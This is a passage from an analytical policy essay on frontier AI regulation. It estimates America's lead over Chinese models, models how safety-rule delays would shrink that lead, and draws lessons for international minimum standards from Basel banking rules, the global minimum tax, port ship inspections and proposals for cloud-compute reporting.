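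Measured effects can be smaller than predicted ones because governments soften the rules for exposed industries. The EU gave many factories free emission permits, and permits were cheap for much of the period that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied. Companies may also find cheaper ways to comply than economists expected, and a simple model can omit the costs of moving or of replacing a supplier.

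Disclosure laws for AI also cost developers little compared with their other spending, so this research suggests that such laws would displace little business. But AI is much easier to trade than cement. A software company can often replace an American model with a Chinese one by changing a few lines of code. Its willingness to switch depends on how good the Chinese model is.

### How far behind is China?

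Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7, but those data end in December 2025. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of how well models build website and app interfaces. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months.

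Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while they reached 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But earlier British tests suggested the gap in hacking was narrowing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a finding that leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

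The newest figures depend heavily on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that another index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, gave Kimi 55 points in October, three fewer than the leader. The company then added harder tasks and more unpublished tests. 祁 reports that Kimi now has 47 points and ranks twelfth, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Some of that change is due to newer American models, but the new tests clearly matter too.

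*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. All these comparisons leave out any stronger models that American laboratories have not released. A reasonable estimate for the end of 2026 is therefore a lead of three to ten months, with a longer lead more likely on difficult tasks.

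### Few chips, but a cheaper route

Chinese developers have far less compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. That estimate excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then, roughly a third of China's total, which would therefore be about 2 million. Google alone had about 5 million. Chinese factories can't close the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

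Chinese developers stay fairly close because following costs less than leading. American laboratories pay huge sums for new training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Their followers buy these later at a steep discount, according to Interconnects. Followers can also train on answers from the leaders' models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Chinese companies haven't confirmed all the details, according to 祁, and nobody knows how much these exchanges improved their models.

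If followers depend on leaders in this way, a rule that delays an American model also delays the Chinese developers who would have learned from it. The lead would then shrink by less than the length of the delay.

Chinese models can win customers without being the best. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one comparison and cost 40% less, according to Axios. Its developer, Moonshot, also publishes the model's weights, so American companies can run it on their own servers. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Those reasons have nothing to do with gaps in safety law, but if a rule made American models more expensive or more likely to refuse requests, more companies might make the same choice.

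So far, the Chinese companies earn little from this popularity. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese developers are regulated too. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file details of their algorithms and undergo security assessments. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. After the authorities standardised the paperwork, most later models passed within weeks. California's SB 53 doesn't require approval before release, so in that respect China is stricter.

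However, China's rules mainly control content, including whether a model's answers respect "core socialist values". They apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a laboratory that trains a model and uses it internally. The government also dropped a plan to license every service in advance.

The Chinese document closest to American safety law is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025. It covers help with weapons and the loss of human control over AI, but companies don't have to follow it. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. American developers can fairly complain that their Chinese rivals have lighter duties on catastrophic risk, but those rivals still can't release whatever they like at home.

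### How much time would a safety rule take?

No one seems to have measured how long SB 53 delays a release, and the related figures vary widely. Rinehart's highest estimate for New York's bill was 2,810 hours of work in the first year. Ten people could do that in about seven weeks, mostly while the model was still in training. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from several months in the past. A law could therefore add anywhere from almost nothing, if it accepted the newer practice, to months, if it restored the old one.

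The table shows how different delays would change an American lead of three or nine months. It assumes that Chinese developers keep up their pace and that the rule doesn't delay their models.

| Delay to every American release | Three-month lead becomes | Nine-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Three months | no lead | 6 months |
| Six months | 3 months behind | 3 months |

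These losses don't grow from year to year. If every model comes out three months late, the lead shrinks by three months once and then stays the same. The developer's technical lead may shrink by less than that, because it can use the delayed model internally to build the next one.

A rule that slowed research itself would shrink the lead more over time. If it made American developers 10% slower, they would make 10.8 months of progress each year and lose 1.2 months of their lead. A seven-month lead would disappear in a little under six years.

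If the rule covered every model sold in the United States, Moonshot would have to wait too, or give up lawful sales there. American developers could still lose customers in countries without the rule.

### A long pause in one country

Suppose the United States stopped training new frontier models for two years and China didn't. If Chinese developers started seven months behind and kept up their usual pace, they would catch up after seven months and be 17 months ahead by the end.

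Chinese labs would probably slow down, because they would have no new American models to learn from and would still be short of chips. At half their usual pace, they would close the seven-month gap in 14 months and be five months ahead after 24. The United States would keep its lead only if Chinese progress fell below about 30% of its usual pace (7 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.29). Tighter chip controls might slow it that much, but no one has shown that they would.

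The United States would still have most of the world's AI chips when the pause ended, so it might catch up quickly. That assumes its developers and researchers had stayed, although a ban on training would give them the strongest reason to leave. A pause in China alone would widen the American lead but would not cover the most capable models, which are American. A pause in both countries would avoid these problems, but their governments have only begun to talk about AI risks.

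## Do agreed minimum standards stop countries undercutting each other?

A government that fears losing AI companies to a laxer country may weaken its safety rules first. If several governments do this, they can all end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. The usual remedy is a minimum standard, a level of regulation that several countries agree not to go below.

An example with invented numbers shows when an agreed minimum standard helps. Two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to adopt a strict safety rule.

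- Each country's rule prevents harm worth $3 billion a year to A and $3 billion a year to B, because AI accidents and attacks cross borders.
- The rule costs the country that adopts it $1 billion a year.
- If only one country is strict, business worth $4 billion a year moves to the other.

The table shows what each country gains, in billions of dollars a year.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
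| A is strict | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −2, B: 7 |
| A is lax | A: 7, B: −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A does better by being lax whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B is strict, and 0 instead of −2 if B is lax. B faces the same choice, so both end up lax and get 0, although each would get 5 if both were strict.

A penalty can remove the temptation to undercut that remains when countries only promise to be strict. If A restricts trade with a lax B and this costs B $3 billion, B earns only $4 billion by undercutting, less than the $5 billion it gets by keeping the agreement. If both countries are already lax, however, neither imposes the penalty, and neither wants to be the first to tighten its rules. A minimum standard therefore needs enough members from the start to impose the penalty.

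An agreed minimum standard also fails if a country gains too much by staying out. Suppose B has almost no AI industry and values the new business at $8 billion for the jobs and influence it brings. Undercutting is then worth $11 billion to B, and the penalty would have to exceed $6 billion. A government that doesn't believe in the danger is even harder to persuade, because it sees the strict rule as a $1 billion cost with no benefit. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expect some sceptical states to court AI investment with light rules, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes.

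The dilemma disappears if little business moves. A's own rule brings it a net benefit of $2 billion, so A should adopt the rule alone as long as it loses less than $2 billion of business. Disclosure laws seem to drive away very little business, so a country can pass one without waiting for others. Agreement matters much more for rules that delay releases or limit training.

Common minimum standards also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists long negotiations, lost sovereignty and less room to experiment with different rules. The last is a serious drawback in AI because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best.

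### Bank rules without a treaty

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from 27 jurisdictions, wrote the Basel accords, which set the 8% minimum for bank capital. The committee's decisions "have no legal force", according to its *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). Members promise to write the standards into their own laws. The committee compares each member's rules with the agreed text and publishes a grade, but it can't fine anyone.

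The grades have had some effect. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that reviewers found 98 flaws in national versions of Basel III, the standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They considered 32 of them material, and members have dealt with most of the 98. In December 2025 the committee graded Britain "largely compliant", one notch below the top, on two of the standards, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

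But a large member can keep its rules despite a bad grade. In 2014 the committee judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", as GlobalCapital's *Regulator Says EU Messed Up Capital Rules* reports. One reason was that the EU let banks hold less capital against derivatives sold to ordinary companies. The EU has kept that exemption.

Members are also late in applying the standards. The last parts of Basel III were due in January 2023. The Basel Committee reports that by the end of September 2025, the rules on credit risk were in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions, but the rules on market risk, the risk of losses from trading, were in force in only about 40%.

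The current dispute is over the output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital by using its own risk models. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are £100 billion under the standard method and £50 billion under its own models. The output floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank has to use £72.5 billion. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, it needs £5.8 billion of capital instead of £4 billion.

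In March 2026, American regulators dropped their 2023 plan for applying the final Basel III standards and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute. The new package has no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). The regulators also rejected the output floor, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes 2026). The EU has already begun to respond on market risk. The European Commission will start work on new trading rules to keep a level playing field with the United States (Wilkes 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

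These countries still undercut each other after agreeing to stop, but the minimum standard has risen over time. Basel III raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5% and added a buffer on top. The members now argue mostly about how to measure risk, and none of them proposes going back to the old minimum.

Basel III also closed part of the gap that let foreign branches in London take business from British banks. When a country raises its countercyclical buffer, the extra capital banks must hold against loans made there, other members must apply the same buffer to their own banks' loans in that country, up to 2.5%. Up to that limit, a French bank lending in Britain can't undercut British banks by holding less of this capital. An AI agreement could similarly require each country to hold its own developers to the rules of the markets they sell in.

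### Tax that another country can collect

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinationals with at least €750 million in yearly revenue should pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate. Many countries began to apply the rules in 2024.

Suppose a French company earns $100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%. It pays the haven $5 million, which is $10 million short of the 15% minimum. The haven may collect the missing $10 million itself. If it doesn't, France can collect it from the parent company, and if France doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

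The company pays $15 million in every case, so the haven's low rate no longer attracts it. If the haven keeps its rate at 5%, it only loses $10 million in tax to another country. This design is much better than Basel's because a country that undercuts the minimum loses money immediately, and nobody has to organise a punishment.

Low-tax countries responded as intended. Ireland had taxed most company profits at 12.5% for two decades, and in 2024 it began charging large groups 15%. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large groups in 2025.

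The 15% minimum tax has exceptions, though. Companies can exclude a small percentage of their payroll and physical assets from the calculation, so a country with real factories can still tax them a little below 15%. The rules also treat some tax credits almost like cash grants. In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated that such exceptions had cut the expected revenue roughly in half. Governments can also compete in other ways. Vietnam, for example, set up a fund to subsidise high-tech investors, financed partly by the new tax.

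The largest gap opened in January 2026, when the participating countries exempted multinationals with American parent companies from the two backup taxes. The United States had argued that its own minimum tax on foreign profits was enough, and in 2025 Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that disagreed.

The American tax depends on a company's average tax rate across countries. If an American group earns $100 million in the haven at 5% and another $100 million in Germany at 30%, its average rate is 17.5%, and it will usually owe the United States nothing more. The French company still owes the extra $10 million. Havens can collect the 15% minimum from American subsidiaries, and many now do, but they have less reason to if no other country would collect the tax instead.

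It is too early to say how much profit the minimum tax has moved out of havens. Companies' first returns, for 2024, were due only in mid-2026, and the longest series of estimates of profit shifting ends in 2023. The best evidence of the tax's effect so far is that havens changed their laws. The American exemption shows that even a self-enforcing minimum depends on the consent of the largest economy, where most frontier developers are also based.

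### Inspecting ships in port

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled its cargo along the French coast. A ship's country of registration is supposed to enforce international safety rules on it, but some registries earned fees from shipowners and checked very little. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum, a non-treaty agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports.

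Inspectors apply the main international conventions on safety and pollution, whatever flag a ship flies. They must not treat ships from countries that never signed more favourably than other ships, so registering in one of those countries doesn't exempt a ship from the rules. Inspectors can detain a ship with serious defects until the owner repairs it, and they can ban ships they have detained repeatedly.

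Members share their inspection results in a common database. A ship that passes in Rotterdam is less likely to face a full inspection in Hamburg a week later, while a ship with a poor record is inspected more often. The members also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on the detention records of each flag's ships. Liberia, once known for lax registration, has been on the white list for years.

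Inspectors detained ships in about 9.5% of inspections in 2000, under 5% in 2005 and about 3% in 2019, but the rate rose to around 4% in 2022 and 2023. The overall fall probably reflects better ships, but the detention rate is an imperfect measure of safety because inspectors changed how they chose ships in 2011 and owners can send their worst vessels to other regions. Worldwide losses of large ships also fell, from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s to 26 in 2023, partly because of better navigation and weather forecasts.

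Port inspectors can check only the ships that call at their ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers, some under false flags, have carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia without calling at European ports. A frontier developer could escape regulation in the same way only by giving up sales in the rich countries where most of its paying customers are.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

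In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that combines features of several such systems and would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries or that were made using such AI in the supply chain. They could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

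The work of checking would fall to different bodies.

| Who checks | What they check | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre operators | Whether customers have licences for large training runs | Refuse to rent them chips |
| National regulators | Developers, large models and data centres in their own country | Grant or withdraw licences, impose penalties |
| The international organisation | Whether a country's rules meet the standard and work in practice | Certify the country or refuse |
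| Other member countries | Whether products and chip buyers come from certified countries | Block the trade |

Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example, licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 suitable chips. That compute threshold is a hundredth of California's, so it would cover many more models. A small country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, but would still impose the penalties itself.

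The strongest version would make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Governments would then need political will to keep trading with an uncertified partner, whereas they normally need it to punish one.

Similar arrangements exist in aviation and finance. The American aviation regulator assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can bar the airlines of countries that fail. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The proposal reports that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is good evidence that such lists change laws, but not that they reduce crime, and Trager and colleagues accept that trends in money laundering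 are hard to measure.

The proposal discusses several objections, including that inspectors might learn trade secrets and pass them to a rival country, as is thought to have happened through nuclear inspections. It therefore leaves national regulators to inspect their own companies, and the international staff mainly see the regulators' work. But the staff may need to know about the latest techniques to set sensible standards. For example, a better algorithm could make it possible to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, and the country that discovered it might prefer to keep it secret.

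Border checks are also harder for software than for aircraft. A customs officer can't see which model helped design a car or write the program that runs it. Trager and colleagues suggest keeping records that follow a product through its supply chain, and admit that export controls would have to develop further. Companies could probably keep such records for the model in a chatbot, but are much less likely to be able to do so for every AI tool their suppliers had used.

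Trade law looks like a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization agreements let countries restrict trade to protect life, health or their essential security, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily. An agreed international standard would help a government show that its ban wasn't disguised protectionism.

The biggest difficulty would arise if a major AI power refused to join. Members could shut out a small haven without losing much. Shutting out the United States would mean giving up the world's best models, and members couldn't withhold Nvidia's chips from the country that controls their export. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a chain of exits or reduce the agreement to its weaker form. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with "just a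 few major players". For frontier AI, one of those players would have to be the United States, and the agreement would still be incomplete without China.

The proposal also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that governments are likely to agree on civilian rules sooner. A government could exploit this by moving a sensitive training run into a military programme.

### What could cloud companies report?

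National regulators need a way to learn about large training runs. Developers can report their own, but a developer that wants to avoid a rule has a reason not to. Heim and colleagues propose that companies that rent out computing power also keep records and check developers' reports. Banks already do something similar when they verify customers' identities and report suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had suggested this to close loopholes in export controls.

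A cloud company would first confirm who the customer is and who ultimately owns it. It would then estimate how much computing the customer could have done, using figures it already keeps for billing. For a customer that rented 40,000 H100 chips for 90 days, with each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the calculation is

40,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

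That is above California's threshold of 10^26, so the cloud company would look more closely. The figure is only an upper limit on the computation used to train any one model, because the customer might have run many small experiments or answered users' questions instead. The chips' power use and the data traffic between them and in and out of the cluster can help the company tell these activities apart. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could probably do this without reading the customer's code or data.

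They couldn't yet confirm finer details in this way, such as which data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Newer chips have secure areas that might let a developer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but researchers still have to show that this works for large training runs.

A customer could also split its work between several cloud companies so that none of them saw a reportable run, much as criminals split bank deposits to avoid reporting. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring both how fast a customer uses computing power and how much it uses in total, and letting cloud companies share limited information.

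Google would be reporting on itself, and Microsoft and Amazon have large financial stakes in developers that rent their chips. Regulators would therefore need to inspect the cloud companies too, perhaps using a register of who owns advanced chips.

The United States began building part of this system in 2023, when President Biden ordered cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The chip rule of November 2026 also depends on who a data centre's customers are, but it isn't meant to find unsafe training runs.

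Suppose the United States required these reports and Malaysia didn't. A developer could rent chips from a Malaysian company without moving any staff, as Chinese developers have done. Heim and colleagues warn that customers and cloud companies would both shift towards the laxer country. The riskiest projects would have the most reason to go, they add, so the US regulator would no longer get reports on the projects it most wanted to monitor.

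An American rule could limit this by covering American companies' data centres abroad, since those companies own most of the world's AI compute. But foreign governments might object. Chinese law requires companies to help the state's intelligence work, and American law can compel Microsoft to hand over customers' data, so neither country's cloud companies look like neutral record keepers. Heim and colleagues suggest that when a customer is from an allied country, the cloud company could report to that country's government, which would then share some of the information with the US government.

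Countries that refuse to take part could lose access to advanced chips, a sanction Trager and colleagues also consider. The sanction would be powerful as long as the United States and its allies make the best chips, but it would cost American chip companies sales and give other countries another reason to develop their own.

### Where agreement matters most

Countries don't need to agree on every area of AI policy. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) assessed nine policy areas against four reasons for governments to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to move to places with laxer rules, differences in governments' expertise, and the need for national systems to work together.

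The report found strong benefits from cooperation in five areas: oversight of cloud companies, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management procedures, and ways to trace the origin of digital content. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, chip distribution and reducing bias. A summary by one of the report's publishers, the Centre for Future Generations, recommends handling these four mainly at national level or with less international coordination.

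The ranking fits the evidence on relocation fairly well. A training run on rented chips is one of the easiest things to move, and the report lists oversight of cloud companies among the areas with strong benefits. Shared evaluations would also save a developer from repeating similar tests for every government, much as a shared inspection record saves a compliant ship from repeated inspections. The low rating for chip distribution is consistent with using chips as a sanction, because countries can withhold chips to enforce a safety standard without first agreeing on how to share them around the world.

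### What exists at the end of 2026

It is already fairly clear what an agreed minimum standard could contain. CSIS found four duties in all nine of the frameworks it compared: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. One of the nine is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 leading companies signed in May 2024. The signatories included China's Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and companies from the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. But the commitments are voluntary, and no government punishes companies that break them.

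Governments have given safety less attention at the summits since Seoul, which CSIS notes have turned towards investment, adoption and national control of technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still lists inconsistent standards and weak cooperation between law enforcement agencies among the unsolved problems. It proposes a common scale of AI risks, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear accidents. A shared scale would help regulators compare incidents, but it wouldn't oblige any country to prevent them.

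The laws in California, New York and Illinois overlap enough that a developer can use the same documents to meet many of their requirements. But the states never agreed to keep these laws, and any of them could repeal its own. The FRONTIER Act would set a national minimum standard, which states could exceed unless Congress barred them from doing so.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier models, have begun to discuss AI, but their talks have not produced a written standard that a developer could break. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

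The EU AI Act is the closest thing to a binding minimum standard. Its rules for powerful models apply in 27 countries, and the European Commission enforces them centrally, so Ireland can't attract OpenAI by supervising it more gently than France would. But much of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, and the Act doesn't bind governments outside the EU. The United States and China, where developers train nearly all the leading models, have not promised to match the Act or to meet any other agreed minimum.
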